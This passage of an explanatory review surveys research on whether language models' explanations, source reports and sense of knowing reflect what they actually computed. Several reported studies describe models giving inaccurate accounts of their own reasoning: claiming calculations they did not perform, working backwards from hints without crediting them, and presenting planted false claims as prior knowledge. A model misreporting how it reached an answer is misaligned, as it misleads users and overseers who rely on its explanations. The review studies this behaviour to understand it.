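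Other models also use methods that aren't taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a method called the Clock algorithm. It works roughly like a dial with ten marks, where 6 is six tenths of a turn and 9 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the mark for 5.

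Claude's account of the school method would pass most checks that rely on reading it. Its arithmetic is right, each step follows from the one before, and it skips nothing. Experts using the method of Shen and colleagues would probably have labelled it faithful. If models write more orderly explanations for mathematics than for facts, labels based on text alone will overstate how faithful their explanations of mathematics are.

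Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own method of doing them. The same could be true of recalling that Paris is the capital of France. Training text contains many explanations of why Paris is the capital, but no descriptions of how a transformer retrieves the city's name. Adults who work out the sum of two digits instead of recalling it can usually name the procedure they used, but Claude did not name its own.

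This example concerns a self-explanation given after the answer, whereas most of the other evidence concerns text written before it. When Claude wrote its reasoning first, the reasoning was only sometimes faithful. In a problem that required the square root of 0.64, it activated features for the square root of 64, and its text described that step. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but its internal features showed no sign of one. When the researchers gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. All three problems were mathematical, so the subject can't explain why Claude's account was faithful only for the square root, which it could actually calculate.

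### The effect of difficulty

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how difficulty affects a model's dependence on its written reasoning. They used questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps.

1. Choose a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the text.
2. Put an error into it, for instance by changing a number, reversing a conclusion or asserting a wrong answer.
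3. Delete everything after that step and have the model continue from there.
4. Record whether it ignores the error, corrects it openly, or follows it to a wrong answer.

The table shows how often three small models followed the error.

| Question set | Gemma's accuracy without errors | Gemma | Llama | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
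| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

GSM8K has the lowest rates for Gemma and Llama, but it should have the highest if symbolic tasks made models depend on their text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, seldom followed errors and didn't show the same steady rise.

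Comparisons within one type of task also suggest that difficulty matters. When the researchers changed a number in arithmetic tasks, Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. So a model can depend heavily on its text when answering factual questions.

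In a statistical model of all the results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. This doesn't settle whether facts differ from mathematics, because the four difficulty levels were groups of questions that also differed in subject and format, and the "type of error" was whether the researchers had changed a number or inserted misleading text.

The size of the effect is uncertain for BIG-Bench Hard. Two people checked a random sample of cases and found that the model had followed the error in 24% of them, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K, so the order stayed the same. Some of the inserted errors in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard only asserted a wrong option or ruled out the right one. A model that goes along with such a sentence may be accepting a suggestion rather than reasoning from a false step.

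A model may need to write out its reasoning on GSM8K without depending on every number in it. That would explain why Sprague and colleagues found some of their largest gains from written reasoning there, even though models can ignore errors in it. Their study removed the reasoning entirely, which left the model nowhere to write down partial results. The other study altered a single number, so the model still had the question and the earlier steps and could work out the right number again.

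### What a model has to write down

Difficulty can't be the full explanation, because writing out its reasoning helps a model much more with some hard questions than with others. It helps most when the model has to store intermediate results that it can't work out all at once.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that language models doing addition decide whether to carry by looking only one digit ahead. For 36 + 59 this is enough, because 6 + 9 is more than 10, so the tens digit must be 9 instead of 8. For 345 + 155, a model writing the hundreds digit would look ahead to 4 + 5 = 9 and couldn't tell whether a carry was coming from the ones. The method works fairly well for two numbers but fails for several, where carries are more complicated. A model that writes out the columns one by one doesn't have to look ahead.

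If a model has a firm answer to a single-hop question before it writes, that answer tends to shape the text. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured how confident models were in their answers before they reasoned. When Mistral-7B was more confident on commonsense questions, its reasoning was shorter, included less about rejecting other options, and more often supported its original answer.

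They also partly tested whether recall limits the benefit of reasoning. StrategyQA's questions require several unstated facts, and the researchers supplied those facts in a second version so that the models didn't have to recall them. The benefit of a chain of thought rose from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama, but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for a third model, OLMo.

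### Text that matters but isn't true

Four of the five tests measure whether an answer depends on something in the explanation. This doesn't establish whether the explanation is accurate, because a model can depend on a false account of its reasons or give a true one that doesn't affect its answer.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found examples of both. They measured a model's confidence in its final answer after each step of its reasoning:

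*cᵢ* = *P*(final answer | question, first *i* steps)

If *cᵢ* rises only from 0.90 before the first step to 0.92 after the last, the text hardly mattered. If it rises from 0.30 to 0.95, the text probably helped the model reach its answer.

The researchers expected a model's confidence to change little as it wrote if a hint had determined its answer and the text didn't mention the hint. But in some models that had learned from the output of stronger ones, confidence in the hinted option rose during the writing, even though the text never credited the hint. The text led these models to their answer but left out an important reason for it. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, showed the opposite pattern on difficult science questions. Its confidence in the hinted option started high and barely changed, and its text credited the hint.

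How often models changed their initial answer after reasoning also depended on their training. Models that had learned from stronger models did so in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for ordinary chat models and for models trained directly to reason. Two models can therefore write similar explanations of the same fact but rely on them to different degrees.

Jia and Mu accept the same limit on their own results. They tested whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the computation that produced the answer. A model that ignores an error in its written sum may have done the sum internally exactly as the original text described.

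### The same answer, recalled and computed

A chain of thought is more likely to contain steps that produced the answer when the model needs a series of intermediate results and can't work them all out before it starts writing. Long calculations and proofs often meet this condition, but single-hop questions about well-known facts rarely do. Recalling an obscure fact can come closer, as when a model lists nine kings of Nepal to reach the tenth. The evidence supports this narrower contrast rather than a general one between facts and symbolic tasks. The contrast gives no reason to trust an explanation the model writes after answering, whatever the subject.

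To isolate the effect of recall, researchers would need a task in which a model sometimes remembers an answer and sometimes works it out. The invented "sharp" operation that Schunn and colleagues taught to people would be a good starting point. For example, 52 # 34 = 44, and the first intermediate result is 5 + 3 = 8.

1. Teach a model the rule, then drill it on the bare answers to some problems until it gives them at once.
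2. Use activation patching to replace the internal value for 8 with another number. If the model works out the answer, the answer should change. If it has memorised the answer, it should stay the same.
3. Choose memorised and calculated problems that the model answers equally accurately and with equal confidence, without writing any reasoning.
4. Ask how it got each answer, and compare its explanations with the patching results.

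The rule might have to be simpler for a model to apply it without writing out its steps. Researchers could also run a factual version of the test by asking how old famous people were when they died. A model may remember that Mozart died at 35, or it may subtract his birth year, 1756, from the year he died, 1791.

If faithfulness depends on the subject, explanations of the sums should be more faithful than explanations of the ages, however the model reached its answers. If it depends on recall, explanations of memorised answers should be less faithful for both sums and ages, because the model would describe using the rule or the subtraction when it had used neither. The explanations could also be equally unfaithful in all four cases, as the model's explanation of 36 + 59 suggests.

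## Can a model tell where its answer came from?

A user who gets the answer "Paris" may want to know whether the model read it in a supplied document or recalled it from training. If the model recalled it, the user may also want to know which training text it came from. Models are much better placed to answer the first question, because a document in the conversation leaves entries in the KV cache, whereas the training texts leave only their combined effect on the weights.

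### Three ways to produce a source report

A source report is a model's statement of where its answer came from. To find out how models produce these reports, Afendulev and colleagues gave a one-sentence document and a question to four open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They told the models to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted their own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. They then asked the models whether the answer had come from the document ("context") or from their own knowledge ("knowledge").

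| Document | Capital of France, according to the model | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | knowledge |

They considered three explanations, which make different predictions.

1. The model rereads the document when the user asks about the source. Changing the document after the answer should then change the report.
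2. The model judges the answer against what it knows. "Tokyo" conflicts with its knowledge, so it must have come from the document. Two conversations with the same answer should then get the same report.
3. The model reads a trace that its earlier processing left in the cache. Moving the trace to another conversation should then move the report with it.

The second explanation can't be enough by itself, because the models gave both reports about "Paris". But a model could combine the two explanations by rereading the document to check whether it supports the answer.

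### Moving the trace to another conversation

Afendulev and colleagues edited the cache after the models had answered but before asking them where their answers came from. In one test, they deleted the entries for the Tokyo document or replaced them with entries for an irrelevant one. No model changed any of its reports, although the models could quote the replacement document when asked. Inserting the Paris document after a model had answered "Paris" from memory made no difference either. The models were therefore not relying on the document entries in the cache at the time they were asked about the source.

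The main experiment left the document alone and moved the cached question and answer.

1. Run a model on the document about Paris. It answers "Paris" and, if asked, reports "context".
2. Run it on the document about snow. It answers "Paris" and, if asked, reports "knowledge".
3. Copy the keys and values for the question and answer from the first conversation into the second. Leave the document about snow in place.
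4. Ask about the source in the second conversation.

After the cache is transplanted, the model reports that "Paris" came from the document, although its only document is about snow. The report followed the transplanted cache for 100% of eligible facts in all four models, and the reverse transplant worked equally well. Copying the cache from a conversation with the same kind of document never changed a report. When the documents were Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the cache.

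The visible words were the same before and after the transplant, so the models must have used something they had computed while answering. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggested the same thing, but there the experimenter had injected the state, while here it came from the model's ordinary processing. This is good evidence against the claim that a model asked about an earlier answer can use only the visible text.

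In three of the models, most of the trace lay at the question, not the answer. Transplanting the question's entries alone moved 75% to 100% of reports, while the answer's entries alone moved at most 3%. In the fourth model, OLMo-3.1-32B, moving the reports sometimes took both sets of entries. In one test, the question's entries alone moved 30% of reports, the answer's entries alone moved none, and the two together moved all.

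The researchers also looked for a simple pattern that carried the report. For the two smaller models, they averaged the difference between the values cached after a supporting document and those cached after an irrelevant one, then added or subtracted it:

*d* = mean(*v*(supporting) − *v*(irrelevant))

*v* ← *v* ± *αd*

At a strength of *α* = 3, this reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports across the four kinds of document. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. The researchers had calculated *d* from some kinds of fact and tested it on others, so the pattern isn't specific to capitals. At *α* = 1, the natural size of the difference, the effect was much weaker and often absent.

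Despite that weakness, the pattern also affected reports when researchers didn't exaggerate it. In a further test, they copied only the parts of the keys and values that lay along such directions, at their natural strength, and 97.9% of reports changed in one model and 100% in the other. When they instead copied everything except those parts, almost no reports changed.

### Available or used?

The trace could mean that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available. A model given the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" answers "Paris" and reports "context", but it could have answered correctly without the document and may have recalled the answer. Afendulev and colleagues treated "context" as the expected report in this case without checking which source had supplied the answer. The Tokyo conversations can't distinguish the two possibilities, because the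 document there was both available and used.

In one experiment, they applied the same pattern while the model was answering, with the Tokyo document in place. Steering towards memory made the two smaller models switch from the document's answer to their own in 71% and 51% of cases, even though they were instructed to use the document. When they were instructed to prefer memory, steering the other way made them switch to the document's answer in 85% and 73% of cases. The pattern that controls the report can therefore also influence which source the model uses.

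The researchers also calculated a direction from pairs of conversations that had the same document but different instructions, so that the model used the document in one and its memory in the other. Adding or subtracting this direction also changed many of the model's reports. But the model's answers differed between the paired conversations, so the direction may partly represent the answer, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated a signal of whether the model used the document.

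Models have information about which source they are using while they answer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, gave four models a false statement, such as that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan, and then asked about the same subject. Every prompt contained a false statement, so the cases differed only in whether the model followed it. A probe trained on the models' internal values predicted whether the answer would come from the prompt or from the model's own knowledge with up to 87% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. However, the probe might have been detecting how well the model knew the subject. Its success also doesn't show that a model uses this information when it reports a source.

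A better test would use a true document that made no difference to the answer. Researchers could stop the model from reading the document while it answers, and keep the cases where it answers "Paris" anyway. If the model still reported "context" in the unedited versions of those conversations, the trace would probably show only that the document was available, not that the model used it.

The 100% figure also doesn't measure how accurate source reports are in general, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report before any edit. They kept 92% to 100% of conversations in most conditions, but 81% to 82% for one model with irrelevant documents, mainly because it sometimes declined to answer. They used only short conversations and one wording of the question about the source.

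Even an accurate report of this kind would answer only part of the user's question. The answer "knowledge" rules out the document as the source, but it doesn't describe how the weights produced "Paris".

### The same reasoning for opposite decisions

Models often give users a paragraph of reasoning rather than a one-word report. Jeripity Venkata (2026) examined such reasoning in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, looking at cases where a document contradicts what a model may know. The study tested eight models, counting versions with and without a reasoning mode separately, on 200 questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones.

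In one condition, the model saw its own earlier answer followed by a document that contradicted it. In another, the prompt told the model to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", then scored how similar the remaining reasoning was.

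| Pairs of explanations compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, same decision | 0.817 |
| Same question, opposite decisions | 0.784 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given a document that described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. In both conditions, the model recalled that Seki was an astronomer who found the comet Ikeya-Seki and taught the guitar. In one condition, it then suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki in politics, and in the other it rejected the claim. A reader can't tell from the shared facts why the model trusted the document in one condition and its memory in the other.

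The high similarity is partly a result of the comparison itself, because it removes the phrases in which a model states its source, and because the facts about Seki are relevant whichever decision the model makes. The samples are also small, with 3 to 13 pairs per model. GPT-4o, with 12 pairs, was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its decision.

Jeripity Venkata also searched 2,263 responses that had adopted the document's false claim for signs that the model presented the claim as something it already knew. The share of responses flagged ranged from 3.6% for DeepSeek R1 to 15.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures are upper limits, because about 40% of the flagged responses turned out to be false alarms when checked by hand. Correcting for that lowers Llama's rate to about 9%.

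Some of the remaining cases were inventions. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama wrongly replied that there was indeed a village of that name in Nebraska. This resembles the patient with amnesia who credited an invented fact to a newspaper. Such claims of prior knowledge were uncommon, but responses without them didn't necessarily credit the document.

The models' confidence ratings were a little more informative. On obscure questions, models gave slightly higher ratings when they had known the answer before seeing the document, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

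### Telling its own words from the user's

In a long conversation, a model may also need to distinguish information the user supplied from information it generated itself. In psychology, reality monitoring is people's ability to tell what they perceived from what they imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families.

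In some word pairs, the user supplied both words and the model had to repeat the second. In others, the user supplied only the first and the model came up with the second. The researchers then asked the model whether the second word had come from the user or from itself.

When asked during the same trial, the models recognised their own words 100% of the time. Their accuracy on supplied words varied more, and one model scored only 47.9% when the steps were spread over several turns. Many of these errors began earlier, when a model wrote a different word instead of repeating the supplied one.

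In a second experiment, the models completed all the pairs before answering any questions about sources. The last column below is the unweighted average of the other two. Guessing would score 50%.

| Correct source after the delay | Model's own words | Supplied words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback on each answer | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
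| Overall | 47.6% | 66.4% | 57.0% |

Without feedback, the models tended to attribute words to the user regardless of who had produced them. This raised their score on words the user had supplied and lowered it on words they had produced themselves. Feedback removed this imbalance but did not improve their average score. The models varied widely. Llama 3.3 70B could tell the two kinds of word apart fairly well, while the smallest Gemma model, with feedback, gave the wrong source more often than the right one. After the delay, the models' confidence did not indicate whether a particular answer was correct.

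People make the same kind of mistake on similar material, often taking imagined words for ones they saw. But the comparison is loose, and the models had to write out the second word in both cases, so they had to recall whether the user had written it first. The researchers also used the software's default limit on how much of the conversation it retained. If that limit was too low for the longer sessions, the model no longer had access to some of the words.

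Afendulev and colleagues asked about the source immediately after a single answer, so their results don't show whether a model could still find the right trace after dozens of similar exchanges. The word-pair results give some reason to doubt that it could.

### Why training doesn't record its sources

Now suppose the model correctly reports that it answered from its own knowledge, and the user asks where it learned the fact. Each training text shifts the weights slightly, in the direction that would have made the text easier to predict. In simplified form, the weights after *N* texts are

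*w* = *w*₀ − *η*(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

Here *w*₀ is the initial weights, *gᵢ* is the gradient from text *i*, which determines the direction of the shift, and *η* is the step size. The model keeps only the total, which isn't enough to identify the individual shifts, just as 12 could come from 5 + 7 or 4 + 8. Training also rewards a model for predicting the words on a page, but rewards it for identifying the page only if the page's name is part of the text.

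Many facts don't have a single source. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, searched the 97 million documents used to train a family of small open models for texts that answered questions from two standard collections. They found at least one such text for 66.2% of the questions in one collection and 70.9% in the other. The two larger model sizes were more than twice as accurate when over 50 documents contained the answer as when only one to five did. The facts a model knows best therefore tend to have the most candidate sources.

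Training may still leave a trace of when a model learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts in sequence, replacing people's names with meaningless strings so that the model couldn't recognise them. A probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. After further training to report the stage at which it had seen a name, the model could do so with about 80% accuracy, even for names left out of that training.

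The trace seems to reflect how recently and how much the model trained on a name. When the researchers trained the model on an old set again, its names looked like the most recent ones. After the model trained for 30 more passes through all the sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%. Simple measures of confidence didn't fully explain the trace. But even if the trace shows that a fact came late in training, it doesn't identify the text the fact came from.

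### Texts that state a fact and texts that teach it

Researchers with access to the training data can look for a fact's sources from outside the model. *TRAK* (2023) describes fact tracing as finding the training examples that cause a model to produce a given fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) attempts this for a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training text.

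Their method, TrackStar, compares the direction in which a passage would shift the weights with the direction in which the fact itself would shift them:

score = *ĝ*(passage) · *ĝ*(fact)

Each *ĝ* is a gradient after several corrections, compressed and scaled to a length of 1. In two dimensions, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.96, while directions at right angles score 0. A high score suggests that training on the passage would make the model more likely to state the fact.

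The researchers used 5,415 facts to compare TrackStar with an ordinary keyword search and a search by similarity of meaning. For each fact, they took the ten best passages from each method, checked whether any of them stated the fact, and measured how much one more training step on a passage raised the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
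|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Search by meaning | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even those labelled as stating the fact had less effect (+0.52%) than the ones TrackStar chose (+0.90%).

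The influential passages often supply part of what a model needs for a good guess. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For one Dutch man's native language, it was a passage stating that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages shared only a first name with the person or repeated the answer many times. Some were noise, such as a podcast announcement, which TrackStar ranked first for Cadillac's origins in Detroit.

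The gap between the passages that influence an answer and those that state the fact narrowed as models grew and trained on more text, so it may be smaller in today's models. The test also measures how one more training step on a passage would change a finished model, which may not show which passages originally taught it the fact. If a passage taught the model a common fact early in training, training on it again at the end may change little.

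If the gap is real, the training passages that cause a model to state a fact can differ from those that support it. Some of the passages that led the model to call the orchestra German may never mention the orchestra, so even a complete and accurate list of them would be a poor citation.

### Matching the words

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models, which were trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

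1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the ones made up of the least common words, which also tend to be long.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the response.

The tool searches quickly because its index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found documents containing those words and let the user open the original web page.

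Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't treat the documents the tool finds as causes of the response or as evidence for it. A page may contain the same words by coincidence, or in a context that changes their meaning. The tool also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke up the matching stretches of code, so the true source of longer snippets often no longer ranked first. Similarly, the tool could miss the page where a model learned about the Space Needle if the model described it in its own words.

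### Teaching a model to cite

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to make the model itself name its source, which none of the methods above does. They put the source's name into the training text.

They created 100,000 short documents about invented people, each with facts about at least two of them, and labelled each document with parts of those people's surnames. A document about Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin was labelled "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on the labelled documents, then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and cite labels. The test questions came from the other half.

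With the label after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. When its answer was right, its first choice of label was also right 47.3% of the time. With random eight-digit labels, this fell to 39.8%. Questions about two people with the same surname led to largely different lists of labels, so the model wasn't simply guessing from surnames.

A single label at the start or end of each document worked poorly. The researchers think the model linked the label to the document as a whole instead of to each fact. But a label at the end worked reasonably well if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the label. The model also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Without these copies, it could learn facts but not reliably connect them to their source.

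These documents were much simpler than real ones, and each fact appeared in only one of them. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with titles as labels. Adding a title to the end of each document worked badly when a question paraphrased a fact or combined several. They therefore generated extra training text, some to train the model to produce facts from a document when given its title, and some to train it to produce the title when given the facts.

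With this extra text, two Qwen models cited more precisely on every task than with titles alone, by up to 30.2 percentage points. They were still improving when the extra text reached 16 times the size of the original documents. Huang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models without such training invented 86% and up to 91.4% of their references, though those models are now old. Both teams also let their models cite only labels that existed, so the models could still cite the wrong document but couldn't invent one.

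### What "I learned this from Wikipedia" can mean

An ordinary model's claim that it learned a fact about Paris from Wikipedia may be a sensible inference, like an adult's guess that they learned it at school. Or the model may be recalling texts that mention the fact together with the word "Wikipedia". In either case, the model would probably make the same claim even if developers had removed Wikipedia from its training data, because so many other texts discuss both Paris and Wikipedia.

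If a model says it learned the capital of France from Wikipedia, that doesn't show that Wikipedia caused the answer unless someone has compared the model with one trained without Wikipedia. For a fact this common, both models would probably give the same answer.

Source-aware training lets a model make a more specific claim by naming an article, which the user can open to see whether it supports the answer. But the model also recalls the article's title from its weights, and it can name the wrong one even when the answer is right. The citation also reports an association between a fact and a title, which may differ from how the model learned the fact. The Qwen models had already learned many facts in their original training before they saw the labelled documents, so they may cite a page for a fact they learned long before they saw that page.

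Researchers could test for this by teaching a model an invented fact from a hundred unlabelled documents and then from one labelled document. If the model named the labelled document, its citation would help anyone check the fact, but would omit nearly all of the texts that taught the model to state it.

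## Does a model's sense of knowing a fact come from its own memory?

A model that can't name the text that taught it a fact may still be able to tell whether it knows the fact. Users depend on this judgment because a model that overestimates its knowledge makes up answers, and one that underestimates it declines questions it could have answered.

Psychologists have three accounts of how people judge whether they know a fact. Hart proposed direct access, in which a monitor detects whether the answer is in memory. Reder and Ritter found that people judge by how familiar the question looks. Koriat found that they judge by how much comes to mind, whether or not it is right. Any of these accounts could also be true of a language model, and researchers can measure and change the internal values behind a model's judgment.

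### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal features that show whether a model recognises a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a model's internal vector *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *aⱼdⱼ*

Here *dⱼ* is the direction of feature *j*, *aⱼ* is how active the feature is, and *b* is a constant. The search had three steps.

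1. Ask Gemma 2, an open model from Google, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs.
2. Count a name as known if the model gets at least two facts right, and as unknown if it gets them all wrong.
3. For each feature, subtract the share of unknown names that activate it from the share of known names that do.

A feature that responds to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One responded to known names, such as "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

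These features affect whether the model answers. The researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of them, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The interventions were also forceful, since the added vector was about twice as long as the one already there.

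Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku described a similar mechanism. The model declined to answer by default, and features for known names suppressed that default. If the model recognised a name but knew little else about the person, those features could still suppress the refusal and lead the model to make something up.

The features also affect recall. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure that it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Changing the features shifted these answers only slightly, much less than it shifted attention.

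This looks more like familiarity than direct access. Hart's monitor would detect a particular fact, whereas these features respond to a name, and a model may have learned a singer's songs but not the singer's birthplace. Still, the familiarity depends on more than how the question looks. "Michael Joordan" looks very much like "Michael Jordan", and the model can tell them apart only because of what it learned in training.

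### Measuring how well a signal separates right from wrong

The same researchers found another feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, that was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about things that were undisclosed or still under investigation. It predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73.

The usual measure in this research is AUC, short for area under the curve. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. If a model's three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and its two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2, the right answer scores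 higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A model can have a high AUC even if its confidence scores are unrealistic. For example, a model that is 99% confident in every right answer and 98% confident in every wrong one has a perfect AUC but is badly overconfident.

### Why agreement between models hides a difference

If a model's sense of knowing comes from its own memory, its internal states should predict its success better than another model's states do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes on a model's internal states at the end of a question, before it answered, to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's internal states.

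On the full sets of questions, two of the three models had no advantage in predicting their own success on facts. Ashuach and colleagues suspected this was because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Their models' results matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

In an invented example, models A and B answer ten questions, and a signal inside B perfectly predicts whether B will be right.

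| Number of questions | Model A | Model B | Signal inside B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | Right | 1 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| 1 | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| 1 | Wrong | Right | 1 |

There are 25 ways to pair one of A's right answers with one of its wrong answers. B's signal is higher for the right answer in 16 pairs, equal in 8 and lower in 1. Counting ties as half, the signal predicts A's success with an AUC of 20/25, or 0.80, although it contains nothing about A. On the two questions where the models differ, the signal is wrong both times and its AUC is 0.

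The researchers therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a probe of the model's own states now predicted its success better than the best outside probe in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. The advantage closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. If the outside probe scored 0.50, the model's own probe would score about 0.525. The advantage was absent in the early layers, appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, and grew from there, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts.

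There was no advantage in mathematics, and the outside probes usually did better on school word problems. The researchers think that the structure of a problem determines how hard it is for any model. Timing may also matter, because the models could write up to 2,048 tokens when solving a mathematical problem but only 32 when answering a factual question. Much of what decided their success in mathematics therefore happened after the probe took its reading.

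The restricted test puts outside probes at a disadvantage because, as the example shows, anything they have learned about the other model's own success now pushes them toward the wrong prediction. The result is good evidence that a model's states contain some information specific to that model, but this information would be less useful on ordinary questions than the result suggests.

Much of what the probes detect is also familiarity. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance. A probe's success doesn't show that the model itself can use the information or put it into words.

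### Teaching a model new facts

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied the model's own judgment instead of a probe's. They asked models whether they could answer a question correctly and computed

*J* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, then *J* is 0.75.

They looked for where this judgment forms using the causal tracing method that Meng and colleagues had used for facts. Recovery of the judgment peaked about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, whereas Meng and colleagues had found a peak for facts about a third of the way through a different model. This order is consistent with the judgment drawing on what the model has already retrieved, but the answer to any yes-or-no question might form late. Tracing an unrelated question about the same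 names, such as whether a person is a musician, would help to rule that out.

The researchers then trained seven models on new trivia and tested them on other questions. All seven answered more accurately afterwards, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. The table shows the AUC of their judgments.

| Model | Original | After learning facts | After also training the judgment |
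|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

A separate experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose answers it had just learned. Its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but the AUC of its judgments fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than chance. If the model judged what it knew by detecting stored answers, it should have detected the new ones.

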